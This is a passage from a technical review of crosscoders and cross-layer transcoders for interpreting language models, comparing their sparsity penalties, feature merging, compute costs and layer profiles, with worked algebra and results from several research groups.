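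They also varied how scarce features were in artificial data, where the true number of concepts is known. With 450 concepts and 4,096 learnable features, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. With 700 concepts and 1,024 learnable features, exclusive features fired more often than shared ones. They suggest that when features are scarce, an exclusive feature has to cover more tokens to be worth learning. The experiment measured how often features fired, so it supports the argument about scarcity only indirectly. However, it shows that dictionary size alone can change what a summed-norm crosscoder learns.

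*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) comes closer to testing the tie. In one experiment, a crosscoder with 8,192 features received two identical copies of the activations at layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B. Under summed norms, the penalty is the same for one feature that writes to both copies as for two features that write to one each. None of the trained features had more than 90 percent of its summed decoder norm on one side, the paper's threshold for calling a feature exclusive. Something other than the penalty therefore favored merging. Limited dictionary size is one possible reason, but identical inputs also give the two halves of a decoder nearly the same training signal, which would keep them alike even in a very large dictionary.

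The saving in places depends on the concept being present on the same tokens at every layer, since a merged feature has a single activation. Minder and colleagues work through a case where this is only partly true. Translated to layers, suppose a concept is present at layer 5 on some tokens, at layer 12 on others, and at both layers on the rest. A dictionary can describe it in two ways:

- Three features: one for the tokens where the concept is present at both layers, one for layer 5 alone and one for layer 12 alone.
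- Two features: one that fires whenever the concept is present at layer 5, and one that fires whenever it is present at layer 12.

Under summed norms the penalties are equal again. This time the split description needs fewer features, two rather than three, so limited room in the dictionary favors splitting. A count-based rule favors the three-feature dictionary if there is room for the extra feature, because on tokens where the concept is present at both layers, that dictionary has one active feature and the two-feature dictionary has two.

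In a second set of artificial data, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues controlled how often each concept was present in both models at once. The crosscoder learned pairs of exclusive features for concepts that rarely coincided, as the algebra predicts. The same may happen across the layers of a language model. Under summed norms, using one shared feature would do little to reduce the penalty for a concept like the "left" entry in BERT, whose triggers change with depth.

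### What happens where a concept is weak

So far, the merged feature has been equally strong at every layer. In a real model, a concept is usually stronger at some layers than at others, and the penalties differ in how they treat the weak layers.

Suppose a feature has activation 1 whenever its concept is present, and perfect reconstruction would need decoder vectors of lengths 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at four layers. Let the penalty weight $\lambda$ be 0.4, and ignore all other features. The best decoder vectors point in the same directions as the perfect ones, so we only need to find their lengths.

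Under summed norms, each layer is a separate problem. If $t$ is the perfect length and $r$ the learned one, training minimizes

$$(t - r)^2 + \lambda r.$$

The derivative is zero at $r = t - \lambda/2$, so each layer's length ends up 0.2 below its perfect length, or at zero if its perfect length is less than 0.2.

Under the concatenated norm, the four layers form one problem. If $T$ is the perfect concatenated vector, training minimizes

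$$\|T - D\|^2 + \lambda \|D\|.$$

The same calculation, applied to the total length, reduces it from $\|T\| = \sqrt{1.46} \approx 1.21$ to about 1.01. The long vector keeps its direction, so the length at every layer is multiplied by the same factor, $1 - 0.2/1.21 \approx 0.83$.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reconstruction | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
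| Summed norms | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Concatenated norm | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The summed-norm penalty removes the weakest layer, while the concatenated-norm penalty keeps all four in their original proportions. At the weakest layer, lengthening the decoder vector from zero reduces the error at a rate of $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. The summed-norm penalty rises at a rate of 0.4, so the total loss increases and the vector stays at zero. The concatenated-norm penalty rises at a rate of $\lambda r/\|D\|$, which is zero when $r$ is zero, so adding some length at that layer always lowers the total loss if the feature writes anywhere else. Minder and colleagues make the same point by comparing $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ with $\sqrt{x + y}$, where the gradient of the first expression drives a small norm to zero much faster.

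If the activation is $f$ instead of 1, the cut-off is $\lambda/(2f)$. If the activation varies between tokens, the cut-off is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f]/(2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2])$. Splitting the concept into separate features would not preserve the weak layer's contribution, because the same cut-off would apply to a single-layer feature there.

The two penalties treat a long tail of small decoder norms differently. If a feature has a decoder norm of 1 at one layer and 0.1 at each of the other 17, its summed norm is 2.7, and the tail accounts for 63 percent of that. Its concatenated norm is 1.08, only 8 percent more than it would be without the tail. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and an activation of 1, the summed-norm penalty would remove the whole tail and make the feature look purely local.

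A zero decoder norm at a layer in a summed-norm crosscoder can therefore mean that the concept is either absent from that layer or only weak there. Minder and colleagues call the second case complete shrinkage and found it in crosscoders comparing base and chat models.

Delisle and Tan's results for two different layers mostly agree with this calculation. They trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B with both penalties, at three penalty weights and with one random seed:

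| $\lambda$ | L0, summed norms | L0, concatenated norm | Exclusive features, summed norms | Exclusive features, concatenated norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,708 | 3,045 | 28.0% | 0 |
| 0.003 | 620 | 1,004 | 7.2% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 104 | 1.1% | 0 |

Only crosscoders trained with summed norms produced features exclusive to one layer. Sparsity cannot explain the difference, since the concatenated-norm crosscoders had no such features at any L0 from 104 to 3,045, and TopK crosscoders had none either. The higher L0 under the concatenated norm is consistent with the penalty table. The concatenated norm penalizes a feature that writes equally to two layers $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 71$ percent as much as summed norms do, so the same $\lambda$ pushes less strongly toward sparsity.

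The shrinkage calculation does not explain why exclusive features became rarer as $\lambda$ rose. A larger $\lambda$ raises the cut-off, which should delete more weak layers and so make exclusive features more common. Perhaps a strong penalty also eliminates many features that are useful at only one layer, leaving mainly those useful enough at both to outweigh the penalty.

### What counting leaves undecided

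A count-based rule does not shrink anything. Once a feature is active, lengthening its decoder vectors adds no penalty, so all four layers in the example would keep their perfect lengths. For the same reason, the rule does not distinguish between reconstructions that use the same number of active places.

For example, suppose a token's activation is the vector $(1, 0)$ and TopK allows two active features. One feature with decoder vector $(1, 0)$ and activation 1 reconstructs it exactly. So do two features with decoder vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ and activations of about 0.83 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK doesn't favor either solution unless the second slot would be useful for something else. An L1 penalty favors the single feature, because the penalty is 1 for that feature and 1.67 for the pair.

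Delisle and Tan show that this matters in GPT-2, where a single direction carries 97 percent of the variance at the layer they studied. TopK SAEs trained from different random starting points built that direction out of different sets of features. Of the 50 most important features in one dictionary, only 6.4 percent on average had a close match in another. Adding a penalty on the size of the activations raised this to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in L0 (from 64.0 to 63.5) or the error. These were single-layer SAEs, but the argument does not depend on the number of layers.

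TopK's ranking score can also favor spanning features. Suppose a local feature writes a vector of length 2 to one layer, and a spanning feature writes a vector of length 0.3 to each of 18 layers. If neither overlaps with other features, the local one removes a squared error of $2^2 = 4$ and the spanning one removes $18 \times 0.3^2 = 1.62$. Ranking by concatenated norm gives scores of 2 and 1.27, so the local feature correctly ranks higher. Ranking by summed norms gives 2 and 5.4, so the spanning feature ranks higher although it removes less error. The summed norm therefore promotes spanning features when used for ranking, even though as a penalty it is harder on them than the concatenated norm is.

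Limiting how many features can be active favors features that are useful at several layers, even when the ranking tracks the error exactly. In a two-model example from Minder and colleagues, a feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 on each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is chosen over a feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 on one model and does nothing for the other. With 18 layers, a benefit of only 0.06 at each layer adds up to 1.08, which is enough to displace a feature worth 1.0 at a single layer.

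### Why Anthropic chose summed norms

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the concatenated norm might seem the natural choice. They give two reasons for preferring the sum.

One advantage of summing the norms is that the loss stays comparable with that of separate SAEs. Any set of 18 single-layer SAEs can be rewritten as an acausal crosscoder in which each feature has zeros at the 17 other layers. With summed norms, that crosscoder's loss is exactly the sum of the SAEs' losses, and merging duplicate features doesn't change it. A trained crosscoder with a lower loss than the SAEs must therefore describe the activations better. With the concatenated norm, merging 18 equal copies of a feature cuts their penalty from 18 to 4.24 without improving the reconstruction, so a crosscoder could have a lower loss than the SAEs just by merging duplicates.

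The other reason is that summed norms reveal features specific to one layer or one model, while the concatenated norm tends to find only shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report this contrast between two models, and Delisle and Tan report it between two layers. The shrinkage calculation explains the contrast but also weakens this reason, because some features that appear specific to one layer will represent concepts that are present elsewhere at a strength below the cut-off. A researcher who uses summed norms to find layer-specific features therefore has to check the apparent ones against the activations.

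Lindsey and colleagues concede that the concatenated norm achieves a better trade-off between error and global L0, the number of features active across the whole model. They think it may be the better choice when neither layer-specific features nor a comparison with SAEs matters. They give no figures for the difference because all the experiments in their note used summed norms, but the algebra suggests two reasons for it. The concatenated norm directly rewards merging, which lowers global L0, and it distorts merged features less. With either norm, one active feature describes the concept with unit strength at 18 layers. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and an activation of 1, summed norms shorten every decoder vector by 0.2 and leave a squared error of $18 \times 0.04 = 0.72$. The concatenated norm shortens the long vector by 0.2 in total and leaves a squared error of 0.04.

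### How causality changes the prices

The concatenated norm penalizes each additional decoder vector of the same length less than the one before. For vectors of unit length, the $n$th adds $\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{n-1}$ to the penalty, so the first adds 1, the second 0.41, and the 18th about 0.12. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* therefore describes additional decoder vectors as almost unpenalized. Every feature in an acausal crosscoder can benefit from this by writing to many layers. In a causal dictionary, features that read from later layers benefit less because they have fewer layers left to write to.

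For an 18-layer model, a feature that writes with strength 1 to every layer it can reach has these costs:

| Assigned layer | Layers it can write to | Concatenated norm | Cost per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4.24 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 13 | 3.61 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 9 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A write to layer 18 thus adds 1 to the penalty if it comes from a new feature at that layer, but only 0.12 if it comes from a layer 1 feature that already writes to layers 1 through 17. Under a count-based rule, the existing feature's extra write adds nothing. The tanh penalty lies in between. With $c = 1$ and an activation of 1, a feature's first decoder vector adds 0.76 and the other 17 together add 0.24. Summed norms add 1 for the layer 18 write whether the feature is new or existing.

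The discount affects which layer a causal dictionary reads a concept from. Take the earlier example of a concept that is faint at layer 3 and clear from layer 6, and suppose for simplicity that its decoder vectors have length 1 at layers 3 to 10. A weakly causal crosscoder can cover all eight layers with the noisy feature at layer 3, or use that feature only for layers 3 to 5 and cover layers 6 to 10 with a second, more reliable feature at layer 6. Under the concatenated norm, the penalty is $\sqrt{8} = 2.83$ for the single feature and $\sqrt{3} + \sqrt{5} = 3.97$ for the pair, so the pair is favored only if it reduces the error by more than $1.14\lambda$. Under a count, it must reduce the error by more than $\lambda$. Under summed norms, the penalty is 8 either way, and the pair requires only one more feature in the dictionary.

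The discount can also favor leaving out a step of the model's computation. Suppose the MLP at layer 5 computes concept B, and the MLP at layer 9 computes concept C from B. A CLT that represents both steps has a feature at layer 5 that writes B and a feature at layer 9 that writes C, each at strength 1. If the input to layer 5 is enough to predict C, the layer 5 feature can write both concepts, making the layer 9 feature unnecessary. The penalty then falls from 2 to 1.41 under the concatenated norm, and from 2 to 1 if it counts active features. The reconstruction may be just as good, but the dictionary no longer shows that the model computed C from B. If predicting C that early takes several additional features, their penalties can cancel the reduction. CLTs have nevertheless skipped such steps in a small model whose true circuit was known.

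*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* proposes summed norms as the most direct remedy, since both versions would then have a penalty of 2. But the version that skips a step would still use one fewer place in the dictionary, and when places are scarce, that is enough to favor merging even if the penalties are equal. This may be why a reader who tried summed norms in CLTs for Qwen 3 models reported little change in how the active features were spread over the layers.

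## Training runs compared on error, sparsity and compute

A crosscoder with limited dictionary space can gain from merging features even if its penalty does not reward merging. The size of the gain depends on how much the layers of a real model have in common, which researchers can only find out by training dictionaries and comparing them.

### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

In the note that introduced crosscoders, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a language model, and a separate SAE at each layer. They used the same penalty weight $\lambda$ throughout. For both designs, they varied the number of features and the number of training steps, then picked the best number of features for each compute budget. The same amount of compute can train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer, and the best balance may differ between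 the designs.

The crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than the SAEs with the same total number of features, but a higher loss with the same compute. At large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The two results are consistent because a crosscoder feature has 18 times as many weights as an SAE feature, so it has to replace 18 SAE features for the two designs to need equal compute. If both designs train for the same number of steps, a twofold disadvantage in compute means that each crosscoder feature replaced about nine SAE features. For example, a crosscoder with 1 million features would match SAEs with 9 million in total, using $18/9 = 2$ times the compute. This estimate is rough, since the best number of steps may have differed between the designs. But it suggests that merging was extensive, although merging does not directly reduce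 the summed-norm penalty.

Merging may not explain the whole gain. Reading many layers may also make feature detection more reliable, and the total loss does not separate the two effects. Demou and colleagues, who used other models and count-based sparsity, conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features.

The comparison also covers only one value of $\lambda$, and so only one weighting of sparsity against error. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure interpretability systematically. Their impression was that crosscoder features were about as interpretable as SAE features, and that those peaking at a particular layer resembled the features of an SAE trained on that layer.

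### Counting active features by layer or by model

The crosscoder's advantage looks much larger if L0 is counted over the whole model. Suppose that 50 concepts are present at every layer on some token. Forty of them persist through all 18 layers, and the other ten are different at each layer. If both kinds of dictionary represent every concept perfectly, and the crosscoder merges whatever it can, the counts are:

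| | 18 SAEs | Acausal crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features contributing to one layer | 50 | 50 |
| Pairs of an active feature and a layer it writes to | 900 | 900 |
| Active features in the whole model | 900 | 220 |

The crosscoder needs 40 features for the persistent concepts and $18 \times 10 = 180$ for the others. Summed norms approximate the number of pairs, so the training loss shows no difference in sparsity here. The loss rewards merging only if the crosscoder uses the dictionary slots it saves to reduce the error, whereas the global count rewards merging directly.

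Lindsey and colleagues plotted error against global L0 for the dictionaries with the best training loss at several compute budgets. They report a "dramatic benefit" for the crosscoder over separate SAEs on this measure, even at equal compute. The size of the benefit partly reflects the choice of baseline, because even good separate SAEs cannot merge their copies of a concept.

A stricter baseline would group SAE features that fire on the same tokens and count each group once. Lindsey and colleagues accept that this could in theory consolidate features as a crosscoder does, but they expect it to be difficult in practice because SAE training is partly random. One SAE might learn a single feature for European capitals while the SAE at the next layer learns one for Paris and another for the rest, so the features don't match one to one. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning the groups during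 training, which is one benefit of its extra compute.

SAEs therefore do equally well with half the compute if a researcher only wants to describe layer 10. The crosscoder's advantage matters when tracing a computation through all 18 layers, because every copy of a feature is another node to inspect.

### Restricting where features read and write

Lindsey and colleagues repeated the experiment with weakly causal crosscoders, which needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to reach the same loss. They used compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal crosscoder and slightly less efficiently than the SAEs.

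These results also fit the weight counts. In an 18-layer model, an acausal feature has $36d$ weights and a weakly causal one has $10.5d$ on average. If the two designs need similar compute for the same loss, the weakly causal dictionary has to be about 3.4 times as large. The last two columns of the table below are relative to the acausal crosscoder. The SAE feature count and the compute range for the weakly causal crosscoder are calculations that assume equal numbers of training steps.

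| Design | Weights per feature | Features for equal loss | Compute for equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 separate SAEs | $2d$ | about 9 | about 0.5 |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | $10.5d$ | 3 to 4 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Acausal crosscoder | $36d$ | 1 | 1 |

A weakly causal crosscoder needs more features partly because its features can't write to earlier layers, so a concept can be split between an early feature and a later one. Each feature also reads from only one layer. The experiment changed both restrictions at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Testing a crosscoder whose features read from every layer up to their own would help separate the two effects.

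The compute figures exclude savings from sparse kernels, software that skips inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that with sparse kernels, weakly causal crosscoders might beat SAEs on compute. The limiting case, in which the decoder takes no compute and only encoder weights matter, supports this. The weakly causal crosscoder would need $3d$ to $4d$, less than half the SAEs' $9d$, while the acausal crosscoder would need $18d$, still twice as much as the SAEs. Real kernels save less, since active features still need processing and the weights still take up memory.

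Lindsey and colleagues also tried windowed crosscoders, hoping that narrow windows would use less compute while keeping most of the benefit of merging. They varied the window from one layer to all 18. The loss changed almost linearly with the width, with no point beyond which wider windows added little. Such a point would have appeared at about four layers if most concepts had lasted that long. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller acausal one trained with the same compute, so narrowing the windows was no better than having fewer features. The match can't be exact for the narrowest windows, because a one-layer window is an SAE and the SAEs needed half the compute.

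### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for dictionaries that imitate MLPs. They trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on an 18-layer research model. The research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLTs cover 17 layers. The dictionaries started at 300,000 features, and the largest ones reached these values:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Normalized error | L0 over all layers |
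|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 3 billion | 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | 21.7% | 235 |

In the 18-layer model, an L0 of 88 means that about five features per layer are active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues kept the penalty weight fixed for this model, and larger dictionaries had lower error at roughly the same L0. For Haiku, they raised the weight with dictionary size because L0 otherwise grew.

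A harder test is to run the replacement model, in which the CLT replaces the MLPs. With the 10-million-feature CLT, this model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. To exclude uninteresting tokens, the test included only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure does not apply to ordinary text, where many tokens are easier.

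Ameisen and colleagues also trained per-layer transcoders, a separate one for each MLP. With the same total number of features, CLTs did better on next-token matches, reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and two automated measures of interpretability. However, matching the number of features gives the CLT more weights. With 17 layers, a CLT feature has $10d$ weights on average and a per-layer feature has $2d$, so the CLT has five times as many weights in total.

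The graphs built from the two kinds of dictionary differed too. To measure how much one node in a graph influences another, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all edges and rescale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, $A^2$ holds the influence through paths of two edges, $A^3$ through paths of three, and so on. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

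Weighted this way, the paths from input to output were shorter with CLTs. For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, they averaged 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced the whole path with features at layer 1.

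The shorter graph is easier to read, and a missing feature in the middle of the chain can no longer cut off the trace. But it omits interactions shown in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model also works this way, the CLT misrepresents it.

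They use two scores for how much of a graph consists of features rather than unexplained reconstruction errors. As Ameisen and colleagues define them, the completeness score is the fraction of input edges that come from features or input tokens, weighted by how much the receiving node influences the output. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output through features alone. On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

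| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the features explained nearly the same share of each node's input. The replacement scores differ because longer paths have more steps at which errors can enter. If a fifth of the influence at every step comes from errors, the error-free share is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for a path of two steps and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ for a path of four. Shorter paths alone could produce a difference of about this size.

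The example is from a single prompt, but CLTs also scored better on average over 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change of method. However, the calculation suggests that a higher replacement score is not evidence that the graph is faithful, because skipping a step shortens a path whether or not the original model takes that step.

Another test by Ameisen and colleagues addresses that question more directly. They disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way and compared how the disturbance spread. One layer later, the changes in the CLT version and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar values, without the large gap seen in replacement scores. Their error one layer after the disturbance was lower than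 the CLT's, but in the largest dictionaries it built up slightly faster over the following layers.

### The comparison at equal cost

Since CLTs have more weights per feature, Ameisen and colleagues also compared the designs at a fixed amount of training compute. CLTs were better on some measures and about equal on others, even without sparse kernels. This is because a CLT, like a crosscoder, needs far fewer features for a given performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature takes.

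The cross-layer design does better here than the weakly causal crosscoder did against SAEs, although the two causal designs have the same number of weights per feature. At least two differences between the experiments favor the CLT. Its tanh penalty uses the concatenated norm, so merging features directly lowers the penalty. Its L0 also counts each feature once for the whole model, as a graph's node count does, while the crosscoder experiment's loss counts every layer a feature writes to. The targets differ too, since MLP outputs exclude what the residual stream carries forward. These differences could explain the gap even if transcoders don't benefit more from cross-layer features.

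*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, reports an independent set of runs. It compares per-layer transcoders with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, after training on 100 million tokens. The per-layer transcoders had a width of 131,072 features and the CLTs 32,768. This fourfold difference roughly equalizes the number of weights, because a CLT feature in a 12-layer model has an average of $7.5d$ weights. CLTs had higher replacement scores at the same L0, up to a few hundred active features per token. The review describes the per-layer transcoders as worse, but not dramatically so. The order was the same on Llama 3.2 1B.

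The same researchers tried to get the benefits of a CLT with less compute by adding a skip connection to each per-layer transcoder. The skip connection is a learned linear map from the MLP's input to its output. The vector a feature writes at layer 5 then passes through the maps of later layers, so the feature also contributes indirectly to their outputs. On GPT-2, skip connections lowered the reconstruction error but generally did not improve the replacement score. The researchers suspect that the maps also pass on errors from earlier layers. On Llama, skip connections gave an advantage, though a smaller one than CLTs did.

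The researchers had more success with an incremental cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features have an encoder and a decoder vector at every layer. A feature's activation at each layer is the sum of its encoders' contributions up to that layer, so it can change with depth, unlike the activation of a standard CLT feature. Each feature uses one decoder vector for all its contributions to a given layer, which saves memory. Without skip connections, the incremental CLT did about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters. With them, it was comparable to a standard CLT, a result the researchers were still investigating.

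Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also further trained per-layer transcoders with skip connections to preserve GPT-2's output probabilities. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities differ from the original's, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. Reconstruction error (FVU) hardly changed, from 0.226 to 0.23, but the replacement score, a measure of graph quality, fell from 0.723 to 0.705. A ranking of designs on one of these measures may therefore not hold on another.

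Researchers prune attribution graphs before reading them, so training L0 alone does not determine how sparse the final graph is. For a given number of nodes in the pruned graph, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues got the best results by training with about five to ten times as many active features as they wanted to keep.

Training CLTs still takes a lot of compute in absolute terms. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 1 billion tokens would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, or about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor at 50 percent efficiency. Training 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model on 3 billion tokens would take $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, or about 3,844 hours, which is 18 times as much. The larger dictionary and additional tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the model's greater depth and wider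 vectors account for the remaining factor of 2.4.

FLOPs also leave out communication between processors. In Ameisen and colleagues' setup, each processor holds some of the features, and the processors combine their partial reconstructions at every training step. A CLT reconstructs all the layers at once, which multiplies the network bandwidth needed by the number of layers in the model. Sparse kernels would make the arithmetic faster without speeding up this exchange, which could then become the bottleneck.

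### Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues trained weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each crosscoder covers the residual stream at four layers, about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through the model. For every model, they used four dictionary sizes (about 64,000, 256,000, 512,000 and 1 million features) and target L0 values of 50 and 150. The release also includes versions fine-tuned on the instruction-tuned models. The cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which cover all layers, have dictionary sizes of 256,000 and 512,000 and the same L0 targets.

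These targets apply to the whole dictionary, so they are stricter than the same targets would be for separate SAEs at each layer. Four SAEs, each with an L0 of 50, would have 200 active features in total. A four-layer crosscoder with a target of 50 averages 12.5 per layer, so it can describe the layers as well as the SAEs do only if many of its features are useful at more than one layer.

To save training time, McDougall and colleagues initialized the crosscoder from their single-layer SAEs, which they had trained with a Matryoshka method. This method trains the first features in a dictionary to work as a smaller dictionary, so the most important features tend to come first. They took features from the front of each SAE, beginning with the earliest layer. Each time they selected a feature, they excluded the most similar features in later SAEs. They measured similarity as the dot product between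 the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector, which is how strongly the earlier feature's decoder vector would activate the later feature.

The selected features are initially too active to meet the final L0 targets. Training therefore starts with a high target, based on the sum of their L0 values in the original SAEs, and lowers it over 50,000 steps. Each layer also has its own normalization, which makes training more stable when features from different SAEs share a dictionary.

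The procedure partly addresses the doubt about clustering SAE features, since it finds matches across layers without first training a crosscoder. The decoder vectors changed during training but stayed fairly similar to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that SAE features are good approximations of what the crosscoder needs to learn. It could also mean that training settles on a nearby solution and misses a better one further away. Training a crosscoder from random starting values to the same L0 would help decide between these explanations.

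Gemma Scope 2 includes no acausal crosscoders, so it does not settle how much worse causal crosscoders perform than acausal ones. Its published curves of error against L0 cover SAEs, transcoders and CLTs but not its crosscoders, so they do not update the 2024 comparison either.

McDougall and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders and found that CLTs generally produced graphs with fewer nodes and edges. Their example uses the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model and a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The National Data Authority". For any given number of nodes, the CLT graph accounted for more of the total influence on the output. Skip connections improved the graphs of both designs, unlike in most of the GPT-2 experiments, but these two results come from a single prompt.

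McDougall and colleagues do not make it entirely clear how they trained the multi-layer dictionaries. In the main text, they describe a quadratic L0 penalty and sparse kernels. In an appendix, they write that they typically trained multi-layer dictionaries with BatchTopK and then converted them to JumpReLU. But they also describe BatchTopK there as an experiment, and write that they released only JumpReLU dictionaries and saw no benefit in extending the sparse kernels to JumpReLU at their scale. It is therefore uncertain how far their report of lower training compute applies to the released dictionaries. The uncertainty matters less for merging, since the quadratic L0 penalty and BatchTopK are both count-based.

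### Keeping the training stable

Other groups have trained CLTs with results close to Anthropic's. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports a CLT for GPT-2 Small with an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59 percent. But training was sensitive in the replications, which makes small differences between designs hard to interpret.

Training often leaves many features dead, meaning that they never activate. Dead features take up places in the dictionary without reducing the error, so the dictionary is effectively smaller than its stated size. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the tanh penalty needs careful tuning because its weight $\lambda$, its inner constant $c$ and the learning rate affect one another. Poor settings can leave many features dead. An additional loss term can keep features alive, but some of these contribute nothing useful, so the number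 of live features may overstate progress. TopK is easier to tune because it sets L0 directly, though it also tends to produce dead features.

A CLT can apply TopK to each layer separately or to all layers together. Early results from applying it to all layers together were competitive, and Zhuo and colleagues later studied this version in detail. The layers of a CLT can behave very differently during training, so Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues recommend monitoring each one separately. An average over layers could hide a layer that has stopped learning.

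Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) use so much memory that researchers look for ways to store their numbers in fewer bits. The weights worked well in 16-bit precision. The running averages that the Adam optimizer uses to adjust its steps generally had to stay in 32 bits to keep training stable, although 8 bits sometimes worked with specialized software.

Groups disagree about how much shuffling matters. Tokens from the same document have related activations, so training usually mixes tokens from many documents. Ameisen and colleagues found that results were significantly worse without shuffling. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skipping it made training less stable but had little effect on the final dictionary, and they suggest that large batches may reduce the need for it. This matters in practice because storing the activations of 1 billion tokens from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter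 Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes.

Changing how the penalty combines decoder norms can make it harder to tune. Hansen, the reader who tried summed norms in CLTs for the Qwen 3 models, also found that the decoder norms then varied more widely and that the constant inside the tanh became harder to set. The pressure on a feature to shrink is proportional to the slope of tanh, which is 0.99 at 0.1 but 0.01 at 3. If $c = 1$, a feature whose activation times norm is 0.1 is under almost the full pressure of an L1 penalty, while one at 3 is under hardly any. A wider range of these values therefore makes it harder to find a constant that suits all the features.

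## How trained features spread over the layers

The training comparisons show that crosscoders merge features, but the trained decoder vectors give a more direct view of which layers the merged features cover. Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features from their 18-layer acausal crosscoder, rescaling each feature so that its largest norm was 1. Most features peaked at one layer and faded in both directions. A few faded abruptly, as a local feature would, but the fade was often gradual, and many features kept sizable norms at most or all layers.

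Two training details affect how to read these profiles. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty summed the decoder norms, which shortens every decoder vector and removes the weakest, so the concepts probably extend over somewhat more layers than the plot suggests. The researchers also normalized each layer separately. If the typical length of the residual stream doubles between layers 6 and 12, a vector that stays in the stream unchanged has half the decoder norm at layer 12 that it has at layer 6, so a feature can appear to fade even though the model hasn't removed any of it.

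In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained one acausal crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, so each feature had 30 decoder norms. They approximated each feature's list of norms as a sum of four nonnegative patterns. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the late layers. The other two covered the middle layers, one in the smallest model and one in the two larger models. In this preliminary analysis, features tended to occupy broad bands of depth, and the middle band changed most with scale.

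### Drifting directions

In the 18-layer crosscoder, Lindsey and colleagues found that most features' decoder directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but still drifted substantially, even where their norms stayed large. Some features kept nearly the same direction wherever they were strong, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly.

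Two random vectors with 1,000 coordinates typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03, so even a low similarity can be well above chance. If the residual stream merely carried a vector forward, the vector's direction would not change and the cosine similarity would be 1. The drift in direction therefore suggests, as Lindsey and colleagues conclude, that the layers do more than relay these features.

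A feature's decoder vector can drift across layers because the crosscoder has merged a concept with its consequences, even if the model doesn't rotate the concept. Suppose a layer writes a unit vector for "Paris", and a later layer responds by adding a perpendicular vector of length 0.75 for "France" on the same tokens. If a single feature reconstructs both, its decoder vector at the later layer has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the original "Paris" vector, although the model has left that vector unchanged.

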